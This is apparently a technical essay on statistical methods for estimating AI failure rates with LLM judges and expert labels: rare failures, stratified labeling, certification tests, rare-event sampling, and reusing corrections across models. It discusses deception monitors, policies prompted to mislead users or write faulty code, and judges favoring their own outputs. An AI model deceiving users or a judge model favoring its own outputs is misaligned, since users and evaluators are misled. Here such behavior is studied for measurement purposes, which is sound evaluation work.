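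Anchors can also become outdated. If the company's idea of a good answer changes, the old human labels no longer represent it, and experts have to label the anchors again. Public anchors may also end up in a new judge's training data. Zhang and Yang found that Qwen 3.6 could identify 29% of the proposals it was asked about, and its predecessor 12%. The gap between the versions was somewhat larger on the identified proposals, but these were also older and better on average, so familiarity may not be the cause.

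Finally, anchors can't reveal a change in the policy, the model whose outputs the judge scores. They are old outputs that stay the same when a developer replaces that model or trains it to score higher with the judge. Even if the anchor scores are perfectly stable, the judge can make different mistakes on the new outputs, and only expert labels on those outputs will show this. Li's rule has a related limitation. When the judge and the product change at about the same time, the rule gives the verdict "judge", so the company has to correct for the new judge before it can tell whether the product has become worse.

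## Estimating rare failures from few positive cases

In most of the examples so far, about half of the outputs were good, so even 200 labels included plenty of good and bad outputs. Safety evaluations often measure much rarer failures, such as a model writing insecure code or deceiving its user. A sample of expert labels may then contain one or two failures, or none.

Suppose 100 outputs in a pool of 100,000 are failures, a true rate of 0.1%. Failure is now the positive class, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. It is much better than the earlier judge, with a J of 0.89 instead of 0.60. It flags 90 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 other outputs. These 1,089 flags make up 1.09% of the pool, about eleven times the true failure rate, and about 92% of them are false.

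Developers publish raw shares of this kind. In OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts (cited in Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*). A monitor that wrongly flagged one in 600 honest responses would give the same figure for a model that never deceived anyone.

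### What 500 random labels can show

With 500 random expert labels, the analyst can expect to find half a failure. The chance of finding none is $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%.

The difference estimator is less precise here than the expert labels alone, with a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points compared with 0.14. Its residual is −1 on every false flag and +1 on every missed failure, and false flags are far more common, so they account for almost all of its variance. Each false flag in the sample lowers the estimate by 0.2 percentage points, which is twice the true failure rate. For a rare failure, the difference estimator is more precise than the labels alone roughly when the judge's true flags outnumber its false ones, and here there are eleven false flags for every true one.

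The best PPI++ weight for this judge is only $\lambda = 0.08$, which would reduce the standard error by about 4%. But the analyst has to estimate that weight. If the labels contain no failures, their estimated covariance with the judge's scores is zero, so the estimated weight is also zero. The PPI++ estimate of the failure rate is then exactly 0%, with a standard error of 0.

Rogan-Gladen needs an estimate of sensitivity, and without a labeled failure there is nothing to estimate it from. Suppose the analyst knows from elsewhere that it is 0.90. Specificity is still a problem, because its estimate has a standard error of about 0.0045. If it comes out at 0.985 instead of 0.99, the corrected rate is

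$$\frac{0.0109 + 0.985 - 1}{0.90 + 0.985 - 1} \approx -0.0046,$$

or −0.46%. This isn't bad luck of an unusual kind. The estimate is negative whenever the sample contains six or more false flags, which happens in about 38% of studies. Software that replaces negative estimates with zero would report that the model never fails.

### Intervals that are too narrow

The usual confidence interval is calculated from the spread of the data, as estimated from the sample. If 500 labels contain no failures, the sample has no spread, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. The bootstrap, which resamples the labels many times to see how much the estimate varies, gives the same interval because every resample also contains no failures.

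A better judge can make this worse for the difference estimator. With a specificity of 0.999, the judge and the experts agree on all 500 labeled outputs in about 58% of studies. The estimated correction is then zero, with an estimated standard error of zero. The final estimate is therefore the judge's raw flag rate of 0.19%, with an interval from about 0.16% to 0.22%, which excludes the true rate of 0.10%.

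Other intervals don't rely on the sample's spread. The *exact* interval (Clopper-Pearson) contains every failure rate under which a result as extreme as the observed one would not be too unlikely. The *score* interval (Wilson) computes the spread from each candidate rate instead of the observed rate. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution over possible rates and updates it with the labels. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) uses a common weak prior named after Jeffreys, which acts like having already seen half a failure and half a non-failure.

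The table gives 95% intervals computed from 500 random labels, without using the judge. The last row shows each method's coverage when the true rate is 0.1%.

| Failures found | Chance of this | Normal | Exact | Score | Bayesian (Jeffreys) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0 to 0% | 0 to 0.74% | 0 to 0.76% | 0 to 0.50% |
| 1 | 30% | −0.19 to 0.59% | 0.01 to 1.11% | 0.04 to 1.12% | 0.02 to 0.93% |
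| 2 | 8% | −0.15 to 0.95% | 0.05 to 1.44% | 0.11 to 1.45% | 0.08 to 1.28% |
| Coverage | | 39% | 99% | 91% | 99% |

Hofer and colleagues describe the normal interval for a proportion as conservative, meaning that it can be too wide. For rare failures the opposite is true, as its 39% coverage shows. (In their own experiments they use the exact interval as the classical baseline.)

Bayesian methods can have the same problem. Hofer and colleagues also propose a Bayesian version of the difference estimator, which treats the mean residual as normally distributed with the sample's own variance. Its intervals are almost identical to the classical ones, so they too shrink to zero width when the sample contains no disagreements. The Bayesian interval in the table works because it models a proportion directly.

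### Labeling flagged outputs separately

The true rate splits into two proportions. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that the judge flags, $v$ the share of flagged outputs that are failures, and $m$ the *miss rate*, which here means the share of unflagged outputs that are failures. Then

$$\theta = p\,v + (1-p)\,m.$$

Of 500 random labels, only about five fall on flagged outputs, which is far too few to estimate $v$. The analyst can instead draw 250 labels at random from the flagged outputs and 250 from the unflagged ones, then combine the two results with the formula. (This is the same as weighting each label by the inverse of its known chance.)

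| | Outputs in the pool | Failures among them | Labels | Failures typically found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,089 | 90 | 250 | 21 |
| Unflagged | 98,911 | 10 | 250 | 0 |

If 21 of the 250 flagged outputs are failures, $v$ is 8.4%, with a score interval from 5.6% to 12.5%. Multiplying by the flag rate of 1.09% puts flagged failures at 0.09% of all outputs, with an interval from 0.06% to 0.14%, which is much narrower than an interval from 0 to 0.74%. The judge is very useful for choosing which outputs the experts review, even though it was almost useless for correcting a random sample.

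### What the unflagged outputs can hide

The 250 unflagged labels are much less informative. In about 98% of studies they contain no failure, so the estimate for the whole pool includes only the failures found among flagged outputs. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 0.019 points, but the estimates vary by about 0.066 points over repeated studies because in the remaining 2% or so the experts find a failure the judge missed. Each such failure stands for 396 unflagged outputs and raises the estimate by 0.4 points, four times the true rate.

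To find the highest miss rate that a clean sample allows, the analyst asks how high $m$ could be if a sample of $n$ outputs without a failure still had a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05, \qquad m \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 250 labels, the limit is 1.2%, more than ten times the failure rate of the whole pool. The table shows how slowly the limit falls as the number of labels grows. It also shows how likely a sample is to contain no failures in the example, where the judge has missed ten.

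| Unflagged labels, none of them a failure | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence | Chance of such a sample in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 98% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 73% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3% |

To bound the miss rate at 0.01%, experts would have to label about 30,000 cases and find no failures. In the example, those cases would probably include three of the ten failures.

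Stratified labeling can therefore improve the estimate of the failure rate while raising its upper limit. Combining the limits for the two groups gives an upper limit of about 1.6% for the whole pool. If the experts had instead labeled 500 random outputs and found no failures, the limit would have been 0.6%, because nearly all of those labels would have fallen on unflagged outputs. With the example's true rates, the estimate would be most precise if about three quarters of the labels, rather than half, went to unflagged outputs.

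The danger is clearest when the judge misses more failures. With a sensitivity of 0.50, it would flag only 50 of the 100 failures. The 250 labels from unflagged cases would still contain no failure in about 88% of studies, and the estimate in those studies would be about 0.05%, half the true rate. Researchers couldn't tell such a study from one in which the judge caught nearly every failure and the true rate was about 0.05%.

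A prior can fill this gap, but then the prior determines the answer. Suppose a sample of 250 unflagged outputs contains no failures. The posterior mean failure rate for the whole pool is 0.29% with the Jeffreys prior and 0.49% with a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Both priors are standard ways of expressing ignorance, and both estimates use the same labels. A stronger prior makes sense if earlier labels on comparable outputs support it.

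If the judge gives a continuous score, the analyst can divide the unflagged outputs by score and label more of those just below the threshold. This finds missed failures efficiently if the judge gave them somewhat elevated scores, but it doesn't help with failures that received the lowest scores. The lowest-scoring group still contains most of the pool, and the $3/n$ limit applies to it as before.

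### Assuming limits on the judge's error rates

Some methods reduce the need for labels by restricting how bad the judge can be. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate $\theta$, the sensitivity $s$ and the false-positive rate $q$ (1 minus specificity) together. They choose the values that make the observed data most likely, by maximizing

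$$\begin{aligned}\ell ={}& n_{11}\log(\theta s) + n_{10}\log(\theta(1-s)) + n_{01}\log((1-\theta)q) + n_{00}\log((1-\theta)(1-q))\\ &+ N_1\log(q+(s-q)\theta) + N_0\log(1-q-(s-q)\theta).\end{aligned}$$

In each $n$, the first subscript is 1 if the expert found a failure, and the second is 1 if the judge flagged the output. $N_1$ and $N_0$ count the flagged and unflagged outputs that have only a judge score. The first line contains the evidence about the judge from the expert labels, and the second requires the three values to fit the judge's overall flag rate.

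Without restrictions, this method is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. Shen and colleagues restrict $s$ and $q$ to 75% Bayesian intervals computed from the same expert labels. On data about toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best unstratified alternatives. A version that also stratifies the outputs by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%.

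Most of the synthetic tests used failure rates of 40% to 60%, but one set included rare failures. That set combined 100 expert labels with 10,000 scores from a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.99. The table shows the root mean squared error over 1,000 simulated studies, next to the error that the expert labels alone would give.

| True failure rate | Average estimate | Error of the constrained method | Error of the labels alone |
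|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.9% | 1.3 points | 5.0 points |
| 2% | 2.1% | 1.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 1% | 1.8% | 7.7 points | 1.0 point |

At a failure rate of 1%, the method did almost eight times worse than ignoring the judge, even though its average estimate was only 0.8 points too high. A small share of the studies therefore probably had estimates that were very far off. Shen and colleagues warn that the data only weakly determine the three values when the labels contain few failures.

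In the running example, the restriction on sensitivity can even exclude the truth. If no labeled output is a failure, the method knows nothing about sensitivity except its uniform prior, and the central 75% of that prior runs from 0.125 to 0.875. The true value is 0.90. Luckily, sensitivity matters little here. Shen and colleagues prove that, if the analyst fixes the judge's error rates at slightly wrong values, the resulting bias doesn't disappear as the sample grows. They also find that the effect of an error in $s$, relative to an equal error in $q$, is

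$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta},$$

or about 1 to 1,000 at a failure rate of 0.1%.

The assumed false-positive rate therefore needs to be almost exactly right. Suppose the analyst fixes it at 0.5% when it is really 1%. The unexplained flags then count as real failures in the likelihood, which raises the estimate from 0.10% to about 0.65%. If the analyst fixes it at 1.5%, the estimate falls almost to zero. Assuming a sensitivity of 0.80 instead of 0.90 would change the estimate only from 0.10% to about 0.11%.

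### Testing whether the rate is below a limit

Sometimes a developer needs to know only whether the failure rate is below some tolerated rate $\tau$. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, translate this limit into the flag rate that the judge would produce at it, $\hat c = \hat q + (\hat s - \hat q)\tau$. They certify the model only if the observed flag rate is below

$$\hat c - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat c(1-\hat c)}{N} + \tau^2\,\frac{\hat s(1-\hat s)}{n_1} + (1-\tau)^2\,\frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n_0}},$$

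where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of labeled failures and non-failures. The margin allows for error in the estimated sensitivity and false-positive rate as well as in the flag rate, and should keep the chance of certifying an unsafe model at about 5%.

In synthetic experiments with 100 expert labels, 10,000 judge scores and a tolerated failure rate of 25%, Feng and colleagues' method kept false certifications under control. It certified more of the safe models than a test using the expert labels alone, but only when the judge was good enough. Tests based on PPI usually did even better. Feng and colleagues accept the weaker performance because their method shows users how the judge errs. None of the practical methods performed nearly as well as a test given the judge's true error rates.

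Rare failures are much harder for this test. In the running example, 61% of studies have no labeled failure, so $n_1$ is zero and the analyst can't compute the threshold. Even if the sensitivity were known to be 0.90, uncertainty about false positives would typically prevent the test from certifying the model at tolerated rates below about 0.9%, whereas finding no failure in 500 random labels is enough to certify it at 0.6%. Under the paper's large-sample criterion, at a tolerated rate of 0.2% the judge would need a false-positive rate below about 0.045% to beat the labels alone, and its actual rate is 1%.

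One of the worked cases shows how a false certification happens. A small model labeling tweets as hateful or offensive misclassified 41% of them, above the tolerated 30%. The calibration set had only 25 labels. The judge flagged all 8 of the labeled mistakes, so its estimated sensitivity was 1 and the sensitivity term in the margin was zero. This is the same false certainty as in an interval of zero width. The judge also flagged 9 of the 17 correct classifications, for an estimated false-positive rate of 53%. That estimate must have been too high, because the judge flagged only 45% of the large set. The overestimate raised the threshold, and the test certified the model.

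Feng and colleagues also try restricting the judge's error rates to a user-supplied range. Narrow, correct ranges made the test noticeably more powerful, mainly with fewer than 50 labels. But if the range is wrong, the test can certify unsafe models far more than 5% of the time. For example, if the tolerated failure rate is 0.5%, the true rate is 0.6%, and the user wrongly confines the false-positive rate to a narrow range around 1.5%, the threshold for the judge's flag rate is near 1.9%. The actual flag rate is about 1.5%, so the model passes almost every time. The researchers advise using a range only when the user is highly confident in it. For rare failures, they suggest exact intervals because their normal approximation may be inaccurate.

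### Measuring sensitivity on constructed failures

If real failures are too rare to measure sensitivity, an analyst can use constructed ones. Experts might insert known security flaws into working code, or write answers that break a particular rule. If the judge flags 90 of 100 constructed failures, the score interval for sensitivity is 0.83 to 0.94. Dividing the share of all outputs that were flagged and confirmed as failures, 0.09%, by 0.90 gives an estimated failure rate of 0.10%. This takes 350 expert judgments (250 flagged outputs and 100 constructed failures), compared with tens of thousands for searching the unflagged outputs.

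The calculation assumes that the judge catches constructed failures as often as natural ones. This is doubtful because people tend to construct failures they can describe clearly, and those are likely also easier for a judge to catch. If the judge catches only half of the natural failures, the true rate is about 0.18%, and the interval around 0.10% doesn't account for this possibility. Comparing the constructed failures with the 21 natural ones found among the flags doesn't settle the question, because those 21 include only failures the judge caught.

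Constructed failures are more useful for showing that a judge is bad than that it is good. If the judge misses 40 of 100 obvious flaws, it will probably miss subtle ones too. When estimating the failure rate, the analyst should treat sensitivity measured on constructed failures as optimistic and report how the estimate changes if sensitivity is, say, 0.70 or 0.50. Failures that ordinary users reported, or that came from an earlier version of the same model, are probably closer to natural ones, although users tend to report the failures they notice.

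### Sampling methods for rare events

Another approach is to generate outputs in a way that produces more failures, then calculate how often failures would occur in normal use. These methods need access to the model itself, and they differ in what they use to decide whether an output is a failure.

| Method | Access needed | What identifies a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive splitting in activation space (GA-AMLS) | Internal activations | A mechanical check |
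| ALE | Token probabilities before and after fine-tuning | A verdict on each output in one labeled batch |
| Weighted Ensemble | Ability to pause and continue generation | An automatic evaluator's score |

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate the chance that a particular token will be a model's top choice for a random input, where that chance is between one in a billion and one in 100,000. One method, GA-AMLS, starts with ordinary activations (the model's internal numerical states), keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. It multiplies the fractions that pass each stage, so it can estimate a tiny probability from a series of moderate ones. On models with one to four layers, GA-AMLS often beat the strongest alternative when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally.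 Some older methods, which search over input text, often found no input that triggered the token and returned zero.

No expert is needed here because a program can read the top-ranked token. Few failures in real evaluations are this easy to define. For example, whether an answer is deceptive depends on its meaning.

ALE is for failures that a developer has tried to remove by fine-tuning. Reichherzer and colleagues compare the next-token probabilities of the original model, $p_M$, and the fine-tuned one, $p_N$, and push the model back in the direction it came from:

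$$\log p_a = \log p_M + a\,(\log p_M - \log p_N) - \log Z_a,$$

where $Z_a$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. At $a = -1$ this is the fine-tuned model, at $a = 0$ it is the original, and above 0 the removed failure usually becomes common. An unlabeled scan picks a suitable value of $a$, and the method then labels one batch of outputs generated at that value. The batch gives the failure rate there. The token probabilities of its failures also show how quickly the logarithm of that rate changes with $a$, so the method can follow a straight line back to the rare rate.

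In one test, Qwen3-8B had to compare two secret tokens without revealing information through timing. At $a = 4.5$, 124 of 1,024 outputs were failures, whereas 2,000 ordinary outputs from either the original or the fine-tuned model typically contain none. For 37 of 41 such targets, ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by independent direct counting. ALE estimated failure rates near 0.001% with up to about 1,000 labeled outputs, while direct counting can take hundreds of thousands at such rates.

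A factor of three is a wide margin, but much better than an upper limit hundreds of times the true rate. The main weakness is that the amplified failures may differ from the natural ones. Reichherzer and colleagues also estimate the rare rate by reweighting the amplified failures according to their probability under the target model. Reweighting was more accurate than following the line for short expressions that fail in only one way. For longer functions, which fail in several ways that amplification doesn't always reproduce, it was sometimes far off, and following the line was safer.

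ALE still needs a correct verdict on every output in its labeled batch. In the timing test, a parser supplies these verdicts. For failures that require human judgment, experts could plausibly label 1,000 outputs. Using the example's judge instead would be risky. About 93% of its flags would be correct at a failure rate of 12%, but its flag rate can't fall below about 1% however safe the model becomes, so the flag rate wouldn't follow the same line down to the rare failure rate.

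*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates failure rates without changing the model's probabilities. The method pauses many responses to one prompt at intervals and groups them by how likely each seems to end in failure. It then copies responses in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the responses' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The total weight of the responses that end in failure is therefore an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, even if poor grouping makes it less precise.

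But "failure" here means a score above some threshold from an automatic evaluator. If that evaluator were the example's judge, the method would efficiently estimate the judge's 1.09% flag rate, which includes false flags. If experts labeled the finished responses instead, the same weights would give an unbiased estimate of the true rate. Failures that the evaluator misses would still be a problem if the grouping also left them among the many ordinary responses, where each response carries a large weight and experts are unlikely to find any failures.

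## Reusing expert labels for a different model

An expert label describes one output, so it stays valid when the judge changes. A new model produces outputs that no expert has labeled, so many teams measure the judge's errors on one model and apply the same correction to the next model's scores, usually on the same prompts.

Using the same prompts doesn't make it safe to reuse expert labels for a different model, because the judge's errors depend on the responses. Landesberg and Narayan distinguish a change in the prompts from a *transport failure*, in which the prompts stay the same but the new model writes in a way that the judge overrates or underrates.

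A difference in answer quality alone can cause such a failure. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) reports that three judges of answers about images all scored poor responses too high and the best responses too low, with the smallest errors in the middle. A correction learned on a middling model would therefore be close to zero and would leave a weak model overrated. Answer length may matter less now, since *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no bias toward longer answers across 21 judges, in sharp contrast to reports from 2023. The same study found that judges' ranks shifted by up to 14 places between benchmarks, so a judge's good record on one kind of output is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

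### One set of labels or one per model

Suppose the developer in the running example has a new model that answers the same 10,000 prompts. Experts would accept 55% of its outputs, up from 50% for the old model. But the new model writes tersely, and the judge accepts only 75% of its good outputs, compared with 90% of the old model's. The judge's specificity is 0.70 for both models. The judge then accepts about 55% of the new model's outputs and 60% of the old model's, so the new model scores lower even though it is better.

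The new model's true rate is 0.05 higher than the old model's. The table shows typical estimates of this difference (new minus old). "Shared" means all the expert labels come from the old model.

| Method | Expert labels | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0 | −0.05 | −0.07 to −0.04 |
| Difference estimator, shared | 200 | −0.05 | −0.07 to −0.04 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | 200 | −0.09 | −0.12 to −0.06 |
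| PPI++, separate labels | 400 | +0.05 | −0.03 to +0.13 |

Sharing a mean residual doesn't correct a comparison between two models, because subtracting the same number from both leaves their difference unchanged. The Rogan-Gladen correction makes the error in the comparison larger, because the shared specificity cancels and the raw difference is divided by J, which is below 1 for an imperfect judge. The interval is narrow because much of the uncertainty about the judge also cancels, and the rest doesn't include the possibility that the judge treats the two models differently.

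Labeling each model's answers separately removes the bias, but it takes twice as many labels here and still doesn't establish which model is better. Detecting a difference of 0.05 in 80% of studies would take about 1,200 labels per model. Labeling both models' answers to the same prompts usually reduces this number, since a hard prompt tends to be hard for both. Sharing one set of 200 labels is tempting because separate sets of that size for ten models would require 2,000.

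Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that no cleverer formula avoids the division by J. Suppose an analyst applies PPI++ to a new model using only the old model's labels:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \bar Y_{\text{old}} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}).$$

If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the gap between its acceptance rates for the two models is J times the gap between their true rates. The estimate is then right on average only if $\lambda = 1/J$, which makes the formula identical to Rogan-Gladen. In the running example, $\lambda$ would have to be 1.67, whereas the weight that minimizes variance on the old model is 0.61. PPI++ can give a poor judge's scores a small weight when it has labels from the model under study, but with borrowed labels it has to give them a weight above 1.

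If the judge's error rates differ between the models, Fiedler gives the resulting bias in the new model's estimate as

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\theta\,\Delta_{\text{sens}} - (1-\theta)\,\Delta_{\text{spec}}}{J}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the new model's true rate, each $\Delta$ is the new model's value minus the old one's, and J comes from the old model. In the example, the bias is 0.55 × (−0.15) / 0.60, or −0.14, so the estimate is 0.41 instead of 0.55.

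### How a comparison reverses

Fiedler simulated two models whose true rates differ by 0.05. One set of simulations fixed the difference in J at 0.05 and made the judge progressively worse. Another fixed J at 0.3 for the first model and raised the difference in J from 0 to 0.3. With shared labels, Rogan-Gladen's intervals fell short of 95% coverage even for moderately good judges, and when J differed by 0.3, its estimates were further from the truth than the raw scores. PPI++ with separate labels stayed near 95% coverage throughout. The simulations change sensitivity and specificity by the same amount in the same direction, so the two terms in the bias formula partly cancel, and shared labels cause less bias than they otherwise might.

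The shared correction worked less well on real answers. Fiedler had Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. The benchmark's answer key supplied the true labels. A random third of the questions formed the calibration set, and the shared correction used only Qwen's labels from it, as if Qwen were an existing model and Gemma a new one with no labeling budget.

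The table gives the results for biology with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma's true accuracy was 0.766 and Qwen's was 0.718.

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | |
| Raw judge scores | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, separate labels, same total number | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |
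| PPI++, separate labels, twice as many | +0.142 | +0.090 to +0.195 |

The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. This put Gemma 3, the better model, behind on the raw scores, and dividing by Qwen's J of 0.38 nearly tripled the gap. An analyst would have confidently concluded that Gemma 3 was much worse. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also accepted 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers and produced the same reversal. When two judges from different companies reject the same share of a model's correct answers, the most likely cause is something about how that model writes.

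PPI++ got the sign of the difference right, but its interval did not contain the true difference. Its estimate was 0.04 too high for Gemma and 0.06 too low for Qwen, which put the estimated difference off by about 0.10. With the smaller number of labels, each model's own interval did contain the true value. All of the biology results come from a single random split of the questions, so an unlucky calibration set could explain the miss, which is therefore weak evidence that PPI++ intervals are generally too narrow.

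### What a small difference in J can hide

Fiedler recommends that studies report J for each model and the difference between the two, with confidence intervals. A low J is a sign that any corrected estimate will be unstable, and a difference clearly above or below zero is a reason not to share labels. Biology failed both checks because J was only 0.09 for Gemma, possibly no better than chance, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.46 to −0.13.

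In mathematics, the same checks looked favorable. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference, −0.25 to +0.02, included zero. With Gemma 4 as the judge, the values were 0.64 and 0.67. The two models were practically tied, at 0.738 and 0.735. Yet the shared Rogan-Gladen correction placed Gemma below Qwen by 0.089 with one judge and 0.057 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

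One reason is that when two models are tied, even a small bias decides which one appears to win. Another is that J adds sensitivity and specificity, and the calibration set gave a much more precise estimate of sensitivity because both models answered about three quarters of the questions correctly. Mistral Large's sensitivity was 0.060 lower on Gemma (interval −0.099 to −0.021, clearly excluding zero), but the noisy specificity estimate hid this difference in J. Fiedler calculates that the mismatch explains about 0.054 of the 0.073 by which the correction underrated Gemma.

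The difference in J can also miss that a judge is stricter on one model, and more labels wouldn't fix this. A stricter judge has lower sensitivity and higher specificity on that model. If both change by 0.10, J stays the same, but the two changes add up in the bias formula, and with a J of 0.60 the estimate is too low by 0.17.

Something close to this happened on the engineering questions, where Mistral Large was more lenient with Gemma than with Qwen. Its sensitivity was 0.055 higher on Gemma and its specificity was 0.159 lower. J was 0.104 lower on Gemma, though the interval for the difference included zero. According to the formula, Gemma's estimate would be at least 0.12 too high whatever its true accuracy. The shared correction gave Gemma a lead of 0.208, while the true lead was 0.012.

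Analysts should therefore compare the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately across models and put both differences into the bias formula. Fiedler points out that this requires expert labels for each model's outputs, so much of the promised reduction in labeling disappears. Analysts get that reduction only in later studies of the same models with the same judge.

### The transport audit

Landesberg and Narayan test the mean residual directly instead of comparing error rates, which covers any bias in the corrected average, whatever its cause. Their *transport audit* has four steps:

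1. Fit the correction on the old policy.
2. Draw a random sample of the new policy's outputs and collect expert labels for them.
3. Subtract the corrected judge score from each label.
4. Test whether the mean of these residuals is zero, using a stricter significance level if there are several policies.

The analyst keeps the old correction if the policy passes, and otherwise fits a new one or declines to report the policy's average.

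Their main benchmark applies this to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each answered by five policies. The correction came from the base policy, Llama 3.3 70B with ordinary instructions.

| Policy | How it differs from the base | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | Different random seed only | Passed |
| Premium | Larger model, Llama 3.1 405B | Passed |
| Parallel universe | Instructions to imagine several responses and give the best one | Passed |
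| Unhelpful | Instructions to confuse and mislead the user | Failed, mean residual −0.31 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, the corrected scores overrated the unhelpful policy by 0.31. The shared correction didn't change the order of the five policies, but only because the unhelpful one was so much worse than the others that it still ranked last. In the running example, a bias less than half as large reverses the comparison.

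The "oracle" labels, which were treated as true, came from GPT-5 rather than people. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a weaker model using the same rubric. The benchmark therefore tests whether a correction can turn a cheap model's scores into an expensive model's scores. If both OpenAI models overrate the same style, the residuals won't reveal it, and a policy that writes in that style passes the audit.

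With that qualification, the correction worked well. Averaged over many sample sizes and label budgets, the raw judge scores put 91% of policy pairs in the right order, and the corrected scores put 94% in the right order. Intervals around the raw averages never contained the true value, while the best corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Landesberg and Narayan left the unhelpful policy out of these coverage figures, so the figures only describe policies on which the correction was already known to work.

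They also estimate that labeling 5% of one policy's outputs and using those labels to correct the scores of all five policies costs a fourteenth as much as having GPT-5 score everything. This estimate excludes the audits, for which they recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy, or 200 to 800 for four new policies. The correction itself used only about 250. These labels cost a dollar or two with GPT-5 as the oracle, but with human experts the audits could easily cost more than the correction.

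### When a judge scores its own model

Transport may well fail when a model judges its own outputs. Landesberg and Narayan tested this on MBPP, a set of short programming problems with unit tests that provide the true labels. GPT-4o mini predicted whether each program would pass, and they derived the correction from programs written by GPT-4o. On GPT-4o mini's own programs, the mean residual was −0.065 (p = 0.006), which they attribute to self-preference.

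A simpler explanation is that the judge could barely tell good code from bad. GPT-4o's programs passed 87.4% of the time and GPT-4o mini's passed 80.9%, a gap of exactly 0.065. If a judge couldn't tell good code from bad at all, every program would get a corrected score of about 0.874, which would produce the same residual even if the judge had no preference for its own work. A policy that deliberately wrote faulty code had a pass rate of only 56.0%, but its average corrected score was still 0.84, a residual of −0.280. The two policies that passed the audit had pass rates of 87.4% and 87.2%, so they would also have passed with an uninformative judge.

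Evidence elsewhere is mixed. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that a Qwen model tied for first on the chat benchmark MT-Bench when it was the judge, but a panel of five judges ranked it last. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favored their own outputs more strongly when they recognized them, and that the effect grew with length on tests of medical answers and code.

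But a judge may choose its own wrong answer because it can't solve the question, and it might choose the same wrong answer from any other model. After allowing for this, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that only 51% of earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant. Some results show the opposite of self-preference. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its own outputs slightly more strictly than other judges did. Fiedler's Gemma 4 judge underrated Gemma 3 in biology by 0.10 and overrated Qwen by 0.06.

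Choosing a judge from another company is still sensible, but neither that nor a panel of judges can replace an audit. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) describes a study of twelve judges in which most favored their own responses and those of sibling models. Even when all twelve chose the same response, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

### How large a shift an audit can detect

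In the running example, the residual has a variance of 0.19 and so a standard deviation of 0.44. Subtracting the correction moves the mean but leaves the spread unchanged. With $n$ audit labels and the usual 5% significance level, the shift in the mean residual that an audit detects 80% of the time is

$$(1.96 + 0.84)\,\frac{0.44}{\sqrt n}.$$

| Audit labels | Shift detected in 80% of audits | Chance of missing a shift of 0.10 |
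|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.17 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.12 | 37% |
| 200 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 600 | 0.05 | under 1% |
| 3,700 | 0.02 | under 1% |

The recommended 50 to 200 labels would easily catch something like the unhelpful policy. They would usually miss a shift of 0.03 or 0.05, which is as large as many of the differences between models that studies try to measure. The benchmark's own audits had more labels than this, as Landesberg and Narayan labeled a quarter of the outputs. Two refinements make the table optimistic. Auditing four policies at a stricter level raises the detectable shift with 200 labels from 0.09 to 0.10. And the table treats the old correction as exact. If it came from 200 labels of its own, the detectable shift is about 0.12. (A judge with finely graded scores may have less variable residuals, which would make the audit more sensitive.)

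A passed audit therefore doesn't show that the bias is zero. Suppose the true shift is 0.10 and the analyst audits with 50 labels. The audit passes in 63% of studies. In those studies, the analyst keeps the old correction and reports an interval with a standard error of about 0.031, but the interval contains the true rate only about 10% of the time.

Reporting an interval for the shift is more honest. The interval extends about 0.12 to either side of the estimate with 50 labels, and about 0.06 with 200. If the largest acceptable shift is 0.05 in either direction, researchers should keep the old correction only when the whole interval lies between −0.05 and +0.05. Even if the true shift is zero, they need about 800 labels for an 80% chance of meeting that standard.

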